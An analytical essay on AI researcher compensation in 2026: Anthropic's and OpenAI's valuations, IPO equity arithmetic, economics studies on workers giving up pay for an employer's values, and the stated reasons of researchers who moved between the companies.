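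Entrepreneur's *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* reported that Amodei told all his staff in a message that Anthropic would not "compromise our compensation principles" when individuals received outside offers. He thought it unfair to raise someone's pay just because Meta had picked them out, and he feared this would damage the company's culture. He later called Meta's campaign a "unifying moment" for Anthropic.

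The policy concerned fairness between colleagues. It did not commit Anthropic to paying less than its competitors, and there is no sign that Anthropic did so in 2026. In November, Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that personnel cost the company more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year. This is an average cost to the employer and probably includes share awards, so it isn't what a typical employee takes home in cash.

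Comparable figures for OpenAI in 2026 are scarce. OpenAI reportedly offered the most stock of any company at the start of the year, but by August The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* ranked Anthropic first. Both reports could be right, because Anthropic shares granted early in the year were worth much more by the summer.

Altman, like Amodei, credited his company's mission. "Missionaries will beat mercenaries," he wrote to his researchers that summer. He also said on the podcast that OpenAI was set up so that if it succeeded, "everybody will do great financially".

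Anthropic has tried to find out what job candidates would do if money and safety conflicted. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in August that interviewers were asking candidates about this. According to Fortune (2026), they asked how candidates would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

The scenario has some basis in the company's legal form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares, explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. But anyone who wants the job can guess which answer the interviewer prefers and give it without sacrificing anything. The question is better evidence that Anthropic's leaders see money as a serious attraction than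 that they can identify the candidates who are drawn by it.

### What were the companies worth?

The $350 billion in Bloomberg's report was Anthropic's value before new investment, which raised it to $380 billion. In late May the company raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion ("just under $1 trillion" in The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*). On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange. By August the expected valuation had reached $2 trillion.

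AI shares, including those of chipmakers and cloud companies, then fell in the autumn as investors worried about valuations and the cost of AI infrastructure. The sudden exit of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added to the pressure. Anthropic's IPO still raised $81.3 billion on 18 November, the largest sum any company has raised in an IPO, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026).

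Reports of Anthropic's value that month differ because they use different share counts. For the same price range of $70 to $78 a share, *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (The Straits Times, 2026) gave a value of up to $1.02 trillion, while *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) gave $1.4 trillion. At $78 a share, those values imply about 13 billion and 18 billion shares. The larger count presumably includes the options and stock units that employees have not yet turned into shares.

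The same problem affects reports of the first day of trading. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, wrote that the company's value briefly passed $2 trillion and "cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close". The shares still closed at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price. The $1.27 trillion figure uses the count of 13 billion shares. Using 18 billion, Anthropic's closing value was about $1.75 trillion.

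The share price has swung widely since. It was roughly $82 a week into trading, slightly below the IPO price, and above $110 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). On 4 December it hit a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within the first 20 minutes of trading, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*.

OpenAI's value rose more slowly. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March, after it raised $122 billion. In September they offered to invest at a $1.2 trillion valuation, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). In October the company cut its target from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback*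 (Young, 2026). It raised $11 billion at the lower valuation in early November, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI remains private, and in late October observers expected it to go public in 2027, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

### What would a $10 million grant be worth?

Suppose Anthropic gave a researcher $10 million of restricted stock units in February 2026, priced at the $350 billion valuation. The simplest estimate assumes the grant's value grows in proportion to the company's. At a $965 billion valuation, the grant would be worth 965/350 × $10 million, or $27.6 million.

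This overstates the gain because part of the growth was new investors' cash. When they put in $65 billion, the company's value rose by $65 billion, but the price of existing shares did not rise as a result. The last column of the table subtracts the cash raised in the February and May rounds and the $107.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November from the IPO and a private sale to business partners. This assumes that all the shares sold in the IPO were new.

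| Date in 2026 | Valuation or share price | Simple value of the grant | Value without new investors' cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $350 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| Late May | $965 billion | $27.6 million | $23.7 million |
| 18 November (IPO) | $1.5 trillion, or $83 a share | $42.9 million | $34.2 million |
| About 24 November | $82 a share | $42.3 million | $33.8 million |
| 4 December, early trading | $114.44 a share | $59.1 million | $47.1 million |

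Even the figures in the last column are somewhat too high, because Anthropic also issued new shares to the staff it hired during the year. In California, tax could take around half of what remains.

More importantly, most of the grant would not have vested by the IPO. On a four-year schedule with no cliff, the researcher would have earned 9/48 of it after nine months of work, or about $6.4 million at the IPO price. With a one-year cliff, the researcher would have earned nothing yet. The unvested remainder would be a strong financial reason to stay at Anthropic, whatever the researcher thought of its values.

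Across the company, options and stock units covered about 2.8 billion shares, worth $232.5 billion at the IPO price. That is an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, although EconoTimes cautioned that the average does not reflect anyone's actual holding. Employees would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise their options. Stock units made up about $85 billion of the total, and employees had not yet worked long enough to receive any of them.

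Estimates of individual wealth are rougher. CNN cited an estimate that up to 2,800 Anthropic employees, about half the staff, held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million. CNBC put the number with more than $100 million at 400 or more.

Anthropic's seven co-founders, each worth about $20 billion, have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Someone who plans to give money away can have an unselfish reason to want more of it, which makes it harder to tell whether values or money motivates them.

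OpenAI equity worth $10 million at the company's March valuation of $852 billion would have grown to about $14.7 million at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A researcher who gave up $10 million of OpenAI shares early in the year for $4.3 million of Anthropic shares would therefore have been about as well off by Anthropic's IPO as one who kept the OpenAI shares. Moving to Anthropic in early 2026 was probably an excellent investment for many people.

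But nobody knew that in March. The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so anyone who joined that week took more financial risk than the table suggests. However, investors had bought shares at a $380 billion valuation only weeks earlier, so a new employee also had good reason to think Anthropic would recover.

The gains could still shrink. David Trainer of New Constructs, a research firm, called Anthropic's business model "terribly unprofitable" before the listing. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford, told Newsweek that the 17% first-day rise was about average for an American IPO and little guide to demand for AI. Staff who have sold only a tenth of their shares remain heavily exposed to changes in the share price.

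### What does someone give up by leaving OpenAI?

A person who leaves OpenAI normally loses any unvested equity, and perhaps part of a retention bonus if the bonus required them to stay for a set time. Vox revealed in May 2024 that departing employees could also lose their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and OpenAI then dropped the rule. Kalinowski should therefore not have lost any vested equity for criticising OpenAI publicly.

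On an ordinary four-year schedule, Kalinowski would have forfeited two-thirds of her first grant by leaving OpenAI after 16 months. Schwarzer, who left after about 28 months, would have forfeited around 40% of his first grant, plus most of any shares he received when he became a vice president in September 2025. These figures are only illustrations, because OpenAI has not published either person's grants or vesting terms.

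A new employer can also compensate recruits for the equity they leave behind, as Meta did in its offers. Anthropic may have done the same for Schwarzer, or his new grant may have been large enough to cover the loss. Kalinowski had announced no new employer, so as far as anyone knows she had nobody to reimburse her. Their pay, at OpenAI and afterwards, is not public. She probably gave up a larger share of what she had been promised than he did, but a researcher of his rank had probably been promised far more.

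## What does research say about giving up pay for an employer's values?

A compensating differential is economists' term for the pay a worker gives up for a job's attractive features or demands for its unattractive ones. Dangerous work, for example, may pay extra. An employer whose conduct people admire may be able to pay less, and several economists have tried to measure how much less. Their estimates mostly concern ordinary wages, so applying them to AI researchers takes care.

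### When would someone turn down $200 million?

Suppose a worker has to choose between job A and job B. Let U stand for the utility of a job's pay, meaning how much good the money does the worker, and F for the worth of the job's other features on the same scale. The worker prefers B to A when:

U(pay at B) + F(B) > U(pay at A) + F(A)

A worker may choose a lower-paying job if its other features are worth enough to them to make up the difference in pay. These features include the employer's values, colleagues, freedom and interesting work.

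Wealth matters because an extra dollar usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists often model utility as the natural logarithm of wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. For someone with $50 million, another $200 million adds ln(250/50), or about 1.6. For someone with $0.5 million, it adds ln(200.5/0.5), or about 6.0.

If both people value an employer's principles at 1.6, the richer one would turn down up to $200 million for them, but the poorer one only about $2 million. A rich researcher who refuses an enormous offer may therefore care no more about principles than a colleague who would have accepted it.

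The pay for staying matters too. If the person with $0.5 million would earn $100 million by staying and $300 million by leaving, the difference is worth only ln(300.5/100.5), or about 1.1. Anthropic's rising share price may have put some of its staff in a similar position.

These numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumed curve. With logarithmic utility, $200 million matters just under four times as much to the poorer person as to the richer one. If utility were −1 divided by wealth, which levels off faster, the same sum would matter about 125 times as much. Neither curve fits a researcher who plans to give the money away, since a charity may be able to use the second $100 million nearly as well as the first.

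### Do scientists accept less pay for the freedom to publish?

The economist Scott Stern tested the idea on biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had several job offers. He found that jobs offering more scientific freedom, such as permission to publish, tended to pay less.

The result appeared only when Stern compared offers made to the same person. Comparing different people would hide the trade-off if the best biologists receive offers with both higher pay and more freedom. Any comparison of pay at Anthropic and OpenAI has the same problem. The right comparison is between the offers that one researcher accepted and refused, and those are rarely public.

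*Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Williams, 2015), presents Stern's study alongside Paula Stephan's argument that scientists may choose careers out of love for their subject and with little information. People who don't know what they could earn elsewhere can accept low pay without deciding to give anything up. That objection is weaker for an AI researcher with two written offers.

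Later studies found that scientists differ a great deal in how much they value publishing. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work, and found that only some were unwilling to give up publishing. Roach and Sauermann's *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists and found some who would give it up without extra pay.

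Publishing is also a poor stand-in for an employer's values. It gives scientists a public record that can help them get a better job later, so a scientist who accepts a lower salary to be able to publish may be making a sensible investment in their career.

### Do people ask for less from a responsible employer?

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested the question more directly by keeping the job the same and changing only what applicants knew about the employer. She distinguished meaning that comes from the work itself from meaning that comes from the organisation. The Pentagon dispute mostly concerned the second kind, because presumably few OpenAI employees expected to work on the contract themselves.

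Her first experiment used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. She offered 434 American workers a one-minute task and asked which payments they would accept, from nothing to 30 cents. To give workers a reason to answer truthfully, the system then picked a payment at random and let only those who had said they would accept that amount do the task.

Workers who had first read about the company's charitable giving asked for an average of 14.0 cents, compared with 15.8 cents among the others. The difference of about 12% was only marginally significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced it. The response was much stronger among workers with perfect approval ratings from past employers. Without the message about giving, these workers asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed most of that premium.

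In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers. Applicants who read that the company wanted to benefit society and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the others. But there were only 79 bids, and a few very high ones widened the gap. When Burbano adjusted for differences between applicants and left out extreme bids, the gap fell from $58 to roughly $30. The message also promised customers excellent service, and she could not separate the effect of that promise from the effect of the rest of the message.

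Her evidence suggests that workers may have asked for less partly out of self-interest, which complicates the link to values. In the first experiment, those who took the charitable giving as a sign that the company would treat them well asked for nearly 4 cents less, while feeling good about the employer made no clear difference. If so, even a selfish worker might prefer a responsible employer. An AI researcher might admire a company for keeping its red lines partly because it seems likely to keep its promises to staff.

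In *Corporate Social Responsibility as a Signal in the Labor Market*, Dadon, Villeval and Zultan (2024) tested a version of this explanation by varying whether workers might later need the employer's help. The possibility of needing help should have made a responsible employer more attractive, but the overall results did not support the theory. Men responded as predicted, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs a new test.

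For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people asked for details. The researchers randomly offered them $11 or $15 an hour, and told some of them that the company served charities at cost. That information raised applications by 24%, while the higher wage raised them by 32%. On these figures, the message had about three-quarters of the effect of the $4 raise, though the paper's abstract calls the two effects comparable.

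The message also attracted better workers. The researchers estimated that these recruits could produce each unit of work for about 25% less, because they worked faster and more accurately. This is encouraging for a company that recruits on its principles, but applying for a job takes little effort, and the experiment did not ask anyone to give up a better-paid one.

### Do responsible companies pay less in practice?

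Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, studied actual pay in Sweden's private sector from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate 95 industries for environmental sustainability, then compared pay in the top fifth with pay in the rest. Their main analyses cover only men, because their data on ability came from men's military enlistment tests.

Workers in the most sustainable industries earned about 8% less than similar workers in the same occupation. The gap was about 13% in occupations found in nearly every industry, and about 5% for people who moved between sustainable and other industries. The gap among people who moved makes it less likely that sustainable industries simply attracted less able people. The pay gaps for Swedish teachers and social workers are a few times larger.

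Polluting industries may pay well for reasons other than pollution, such as high profits or unpleasant conditions. Krueger and colleagues found no evidence that workers in sustainable industries had shorter hours, and those workers' pay did not later rise fast enough to make up the difference. Within the same industry, companies with the best environmental ratings paid about 4% less. This smaller figure is probably a more reliable guide to what people give up for a particular employer, because it doesn't depend on comparing different industries.

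They also found that companies paid more in years of bad publicity over environmental, social or governance matters, perhaps to compensate staff for the damage to the company's reputation. If AI companies work the same way, the Pentagon deal could have made hiring slightly more expensive for OpenAI without producing many resignations.

### Who is willing to give up pay?

Other studies suggest that many workers would not give up any pay. De Schouwer, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2025) asked representative samples in the Netherlands and Germany to choose between jobs that differed in how much they helped others. Only a minority would accept lower pay for more meaningful work. On average, people valued meaning, but they valued flexible working considerably more.

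People who cared strongly about fairness were less willing to accept a pay cut for meaningful work. They may object to an employer using their goodwill to pay them less. So someone can have strong moral views about work and still insist on full pay.

In *Money or meaning?*, Kesternich, Schumacher and colleagues offered people in Germany a real one-hour job digitising research documents and varied how meaningful the description made it sound. The effect depended on how much each person already cared about meaningful work.

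*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with Brazil's largest job platform in which job seekers, on average, preferred companies with good environmental and social practices. The preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. A 2025 paper from the same project, *ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, reported that these practices divided job seekers more than any other non-pay feature it tested.

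AI researchers are highly educated, so they may care more about an employer's values than the average worker in these studies. But job seekers are divided, so a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms will attract some researchers and put off others, including those who think elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Its advantage in hiring depends on which group contains more of the people it wants.

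### What have AI workers said about military projects?

*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a 2019 survey of AI professionals in American industry by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The survey asked about work funded by the Pentagon, and the paper's title comes from respondents' reasons for and against accepting it. About 38% felt positive about such work, 39% neutral and 24% negative.

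Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones, according to CSET's summary. Many evidently objected to particular uses of AI rather than to the Pentagon as a customer. Kalinowski took a similar position seven years later.

The survey is a weak guide to opinion in 2026. Only 160 of the several thousand people CSET invited took part, and their views may have been unusual. They answered before Anthropic or ChatGPT existed. A negative feeling about military work also doesn't show what salary would overcome it.

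More recent polls asked different people or different questions. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. The title of ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) indicates that Anthropic's position on who may set limits was popular. The survey measured the opinions of the general public, not those of the few hundred researchers whom the companies were bidding for.

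In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If even a fraction of them work at the leading companies, many people are helping to build something they would like slowed or stopped. A researcher's opinion of an industry is a poor predictor of whether they will leave it. Some may stay because they think they can do more good from inside.

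### From an 8% pay cut to hundreds of millions

Someone with $50 million who turns down another $200 million ends up with 80% less than they could have had. The Swedish workers gave up about 8%. On the logarithmic scale, an 8% cut in lifetime wealth is a loss of about 0.08, while refusing the $200 million is a loss of 1.6, roughly 19 times as much. The scale already accounts for money mattering less to the rich, so their wealth alone does not make the two sacrifices equal.

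Some AI researchers may be willing to give up much more pay than the Swedish average. A market-wide pay gap mainly reflects the workers whom employers only just managed to attract, and others in the same jobs might have accepted far less. Anthropic is small enough that it could fill many of its posts with people who care unusually strongly about its mission.

The best-rated workers in Burbano's study also responded most to her message, and in an earlier draft of the Swedish study, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2021) found a larger pay gap among highly skilled workers. Both results suggest that talented people may give up more. But Burbano's workers earned their ratings on tasks that paid a few cents, and even well-paid Swedish engineers don't get offers close to $200 million.

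Some people also treat a principle as a limit that no amount of money can change. The formula describes these people poorly because it assumes that enough pay can make up for any feature of a job. Someone who would never help build an autonomous weapon would refuse $200 million as readily as $200. But people can sincerely believe they have such a limit without ever having received an offer large enough to test it.

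These studies make it plausible that values influence where AI researchers work, and that they influence some researchers much more than others. They do not show how many people would turn down hundreds of millions of dollars, and it would be a mistake to use the 8% figure to predict that number or to prove that hardly anyone would.

### Are values different from good colleagues and interesting work?

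Even if a refusal were confirmed, the reason for it would be unclear. The person with $50 million in the earlier example needs reasons worth more than 1.6 in total to turn down the extra $200 million. If their current colleagues are worth 0.7 to them, their freedom to choose projects 0.5 and their employer's values 0.5, the total is 1.7 and they stay. They would leave if any one of the three were missing, so they could truthfully tell a reporter that their employer's values decided the matter, or that their colleagues did.

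People may not separate these things themselves. *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care About it* used three waves of a large European survey to examine why some people find their work more meaningful than others do. Autonomy, a sense of competence and good relationships at work explained about 60% of the differences, while income mattered relatively little. The survey measured how people felt about their jobs, not how much pay they would give up.

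The experiments avoid this problem by changing only what workers know about the employer. The Pentagon deal was a similar but unplanned test, because OpenAI's staff had much the same colleagues, projects and pay on 28 February as two days earlier, but their employer had made a commitment that some of them disliked. A resignation over the deal is therefore better evidence about values than a move to Anthropic, which also changes a person's colleagues, projects and pay. Of the two departures, only Kalinowski's was a resignation over the deal.

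## Who moved between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and for what stated reasons?

Staff had been moving from OpenAI to Anthropic for years before the Pentagon deal, so judging whether the deal affected these moves requires comparing those before it with those after.

### Leike and Schulman

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led the team responsible for keeping future, more powerful AI systems under control. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within weeks he joined Anthropic in what sounded like almost the same job, according to *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024). OpenAI had never given his team the resources it had promised, and it disbanded the team after both leaders left.

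Leike's move is one of the clearest cases of someone changing employer over values. His work hardly changed, so it can't explain the move. He also criticised OpenAI in the month its non-disparagement rule came to light, so he may have put his vested shares at risk. But values may not be the only explanation, because a researcher whose employer withholds promised resources has a practical reason to leave as well as a moral one.

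John Schulman followed in August. In his announcement, quoted in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup* (Goldman, 2025), he said he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment". He also called OpenAI's leaders "very committed to investing in this area". Two of OpenAI's best-known researchers had joined the same competitor within three months, but one condemned the company's record on safety and the other defended it, so joining Anthropic is poor evidence, on its own, of what someone thinks of OpenAI.

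Schulman left Anthropic after five months to join Murati's start-up and has not publicly explained why. He had written that he looked forward to working there with people deeply engaged in the topics that interested him most.

### How did SignalFire reach eight to one?

SignalFire (2025) found that eight engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic for every one who moved the other way, and that Anthropic's two-year retention rate was slightly higher than DeepMind's. The ratio of moves between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

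SignalFire calculated retention from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and do not always keep up to date. Its analysis covered 2023 and 2024 and included only companies with their own LinkedIn page. Meta's AI laboratory had no separate page, so the 64% retention rate for Meta is for the whole company, including its many employees who do not work on AI research.

SignalFire manages about $3 billion and invests in young AI companies. It uses its staffing database to help those companies recruit, and its reports advertise the database. It lists neither Anthropic nor OpenAI among its notable investments, so it had no obvious reason to favour either. But a striking ratio is good publicity, and SignalFire did not publish the number of moves behind the one it reported. If 16 engineers went one way and two the other, the underlying ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 2:1 and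 70:1. If the numbers were 160 and 20, the range would narrow to roughly 5:1 to 13:1.

It is also unclear whether SignalFire compared numbers of people or rates per engineer. Suppose OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic. If the 8-to-1 ratio counts people, an OpenAI engineer was only about 2.7 times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer. If it compares rates, 24 people moved to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI.

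The speed of hiring matters too. Imagine that people who leave any AI company fill the vacancies at the others at random, with no preference between employers. The number who move from OpenAI to Anthropic then depends on how many people leave OpenAI and how many Anthropic hires, and the same goes for the opposite direction. Dividing one flow by the other gives:

expected ratio = (Anthropic's hires ÷ Anthropic's departures) ÷ (OpenAI's hires ÷ OpenAI's departures)

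Zeki Data, a British data company, estimates that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 research and advanced-engineering staff for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). At those rates, random moves alone would have sent about 3.9 people to Anthropic for each one who went to OpenAI (22 ÷ 5.7).

If SignalFire counted people, its 8-to-1 ratio is about twice what random moves would produce. The comparison is rough because the two companies' data cover different years and slightly different jobs. Anthropic may also have few departures because its employees are loyal, in which case the formula wrongly attributes part of the preference for Anthropic to chance. Still, the ratio probably exaggerates how strongly engineers who had already decided to leave OpenAI preferred Anthropic to other employers.

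In explaining Anthropic's advantage, SignalFire mentioned autonomy for researchers, flexible work, careers that do not require managing people, and engineers' fondness for Claude. It did not attribute the advantage to safety or ethics. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, added the company's commitment to safety as an attraction and gave Leike as an example.

### Is there newer data?

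SignalFire (2026) published another edition in June without updating the ratios or the retention rates. It found that the leading AI laboratories were becoming more like large technology companies, with 9.2% of their staff in human resources and recruiting. The Pixel Pioneers' *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026), a newsletter copied on a blog that month, still quoted the retention rates from 2025.

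Zeki's figures are therefore the most useful recent ones. It used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies in August 2026. It left out managers and executives, which limits the figures' use for studying the two March departures. Schwarzer was a vice president, so Zeki might not count his exit among OpenAI's losses, but it could well count his arrival at Anthropic as a hire because he joined as a member of technical staff.

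A company that hires many people per departure may be good at keeping staff, or it may just be growing fast. The two can be separated roughly, because hires equal departures plus growth:

hires per departure = 1 + (growth rate ÷ departure rate)

Zeki put annual growth in research and engineering staff at about 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. At those rates, Anthropic's 22 hires per departure and OpenAI's 5.7 imply that about 7% of Anthropic's staff and 21% of OpenAI's left in a year. SignalFire's two-year retention rates of 80% for Anthropic and 67% for OpenAI equal yearly losses of about 11% and 18%. These are crude estimates, since Zeki's growth rates may not match growth in 2025 exactly, but both sources suggest that Anthropic kept a larger share of its staff, in addition to growing faster.

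SignalFire also published a ratio of hires to departures in August 2025, which looks quite different. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* gave the figures for engineers as 2.68 at Anthropic, 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. I find Anthropic's figure hard to believe. If 11% of its engineers left each year, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that its engineering staff grew by only about 18% a year. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that the AI start-ups' small size and short history made their retention difficult to assess. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) left them out of its analysis of long-term tenure for lack of data.

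Departures from DeepMind offer another comparison, because the people leaving could choose between the same competitors. Zeki found that 25% of those who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic attracted nearly twice as many as OpenAI, but only slightly more than Meta, which relied heavily on cash to recruit.

### Who moved in 2026?

The table lists prominent moves between the two companies. It omits the unconfirmed report that Kalinowski joined Anthropic.

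| Date in 2026 | Person and previous work | Direction | Directly from the rival? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Andrea Vallone, safety research lead | OpenAI to Anthropic | Yes | Not established |
| 3 March | Max Schwarzer, head of post-training | OpenAI to Anthropic | Yes | Hands-on research, trusted colleagues, talent, research taste, values |
| May | Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member | Education start-up to Anthropic | No | Return to research at a "formative" time |
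| June | Clive Chan, chip engineer | OpenAI to Anthropic | Yes | Talent, values, ambition, a new challenge |
| Early November | Cat Wu, Claude Code product head | Anthropic to OpenAI | Yes | OpenAI's reach, building agents that users control |
| 26 November | Thariq Shihipar, Claude Code engineer | Anthropic to OpenAI | Yes, a month after leaving | Not established |

Vallone had led OpenAI's research on how a chatbot should respond to users who show signs of mental distress. Field reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* that she joined Anthropic's alignment team. Her move came before the Pentagon deal, so it belongs to the older pattern.

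Karpathy's arrival attracted the most attention, but he did not come directly from OpenAI. Since his early days there, he had worked at Tesla and founded an education company, Eureka Labs. He told his followers he was excited to "get back to R&D", and Anthropic put him on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. He was to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up that research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*.

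Chan came straight from OpenAI, where he had been the second person hired to design its own AI chips. After about 2.4 years, he wanted to "climb a new mountain from the bottom again", Pulse 2.0 reported. He praised his old team and said he was still excited to see its chips in use.

The best-documented moves from Anthropic to OpenAI came in the autumn. Wu had helped turn Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from an internal experiment into one of its most important products. Her last day was 30 October, and by 5 November OpenAI had confirmed that she would lead product management for its core products, according to ifeng's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code前负责人Cat Wu宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026). Shihipar, from the same team, left on 24 October and announced his new job a month later, as Sina's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026) reported. Now Finance's *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI* reported that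 Anthony Morris, who created Anthropic's desktop product, also left in the same fortnight.

These lists are bound to be incomplete, because reporters notice famous people and those who post on X, and an engineer who changes jobs quietly may never appear in the news. Even among prominent recruits, direct moves between the two companies were a small part of the hiring. CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026) included nobody who had come straight from OpenAI. The equivalent article on OpenAI, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026), included nobody from Anthropic. Both articles were written for companies that sell technology to businesses, so they lean towards executives.

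A few moves involving other companies are useful for comparison.

| Date in 2026 | Person | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Joe Mellet | Google Cloud to Anthropic | Return to early-stage building |
| May | Ross Nordeen | xAI to Anthropic | Focus on computing, a similar vision |
| Spring | Eric Boyd | Microsoft to Anthropic | Leading models, a culture committed to the mission |
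| June | John Jumper | Google DeepMind to Anthropic | Not established |
| June | Noam Shazeer | Google to OpenAI | Not established |
| July | Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI | Health, a more focused job |

Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Shazeer had co-led Gemini, Google's main AI model. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that they left Google in the same week. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper.

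Changes inside DeepMind may have prompted their departures. The company had tightened its rules on publishing and reassigned most of the original AlphaFold team, some to Gemini projects. A former engineer told Nolan that people who thought they had joined a research laboratory "suddenly" had to build products. These changes do not explain why Jumper chose Anthropic and Shazeer chose OpenAI.

Weng also gave a reason only for leaving her old company, Thinking Machines, where she said the demands of a co-founder's job had begun to harm her health. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors, according to Axios.

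### What reasons did they give?

Eight of the 12 people in the two tables have a reason on record. Sorting their reasons takes some judgement, so the next table separates clear cases from arguable ones.

| Reason | Clear | Arguable |
|---|---|---|
| Role or a fresh challenge | Schwarzer, Chan, Mellet, Weng | Nordeen |
| Values or mission | Schwarzer, Chan, Boyd | Nordeen, Wu |
| Colleagues | Schwarzer, Chan, Boyd | Karpathy, Nordeen |
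| Research | Schwarzer, Karpathy | |
| Products or their reach | Boyd, Wu | |
| Computing resources | | Nordeen |
| Pay | | |

The people who moved cited values about as often as colleagues and slightly less often than the job itself. Nobody clearly gave values as the only reason. It is arguable whether computing power should count as Nordeen's reason, because he said he wanted to "focus on compute", but his job at Anthropic is to supply it and he was not a researcher complaining that he had too little.

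Schwarzer admired Anthropic's "talent, research taste and values", and three months later Chan praised its talent, values and ambition. Neither said what those values were or what OpenAI lacked. Both may have been sincere, but their wording is so similar that praising Anthropic's values may have become customary for people joining the company.

In her post, Wu credited OpenAI with bringing AI to more than a billion people and said she wanted to build agents that help people while leaving them in control. Someone who thinks AI does the most good when it reaches the most people could also prefer OpenAI on principle. A count of people who "cite values" therefore doesn't measure support for Anthropic's red lines.

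None of the eight cited pay, which is the best reason to distrust the reasons they did give. Meta's offers had persuaded dozens of people to change jobs the year before, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were offering shares that might soon be worth a great deal. At least one of the eight very likely considered money. People rarely mention it when announcing a new job, because it looks greedy and may offend both old and new colleagues.

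Anonymous sources talk about money more freely. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people had recently left because of cash-heavy offers, frustration, low morale and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. They were partly explaining other people's decisions, and people may be quicker to suspect colleagues of greed than to admit to it themselves. A financial adviser who works with wealthy technology staff told Axios that even clients with large shareholdings often asked what would happen if their lucrative careers changed. Some researchers feared that AI would soon automate enough of their work to weaken their bargaining power, which would give them a strong reason to take the best offer now and little reason to post about it.

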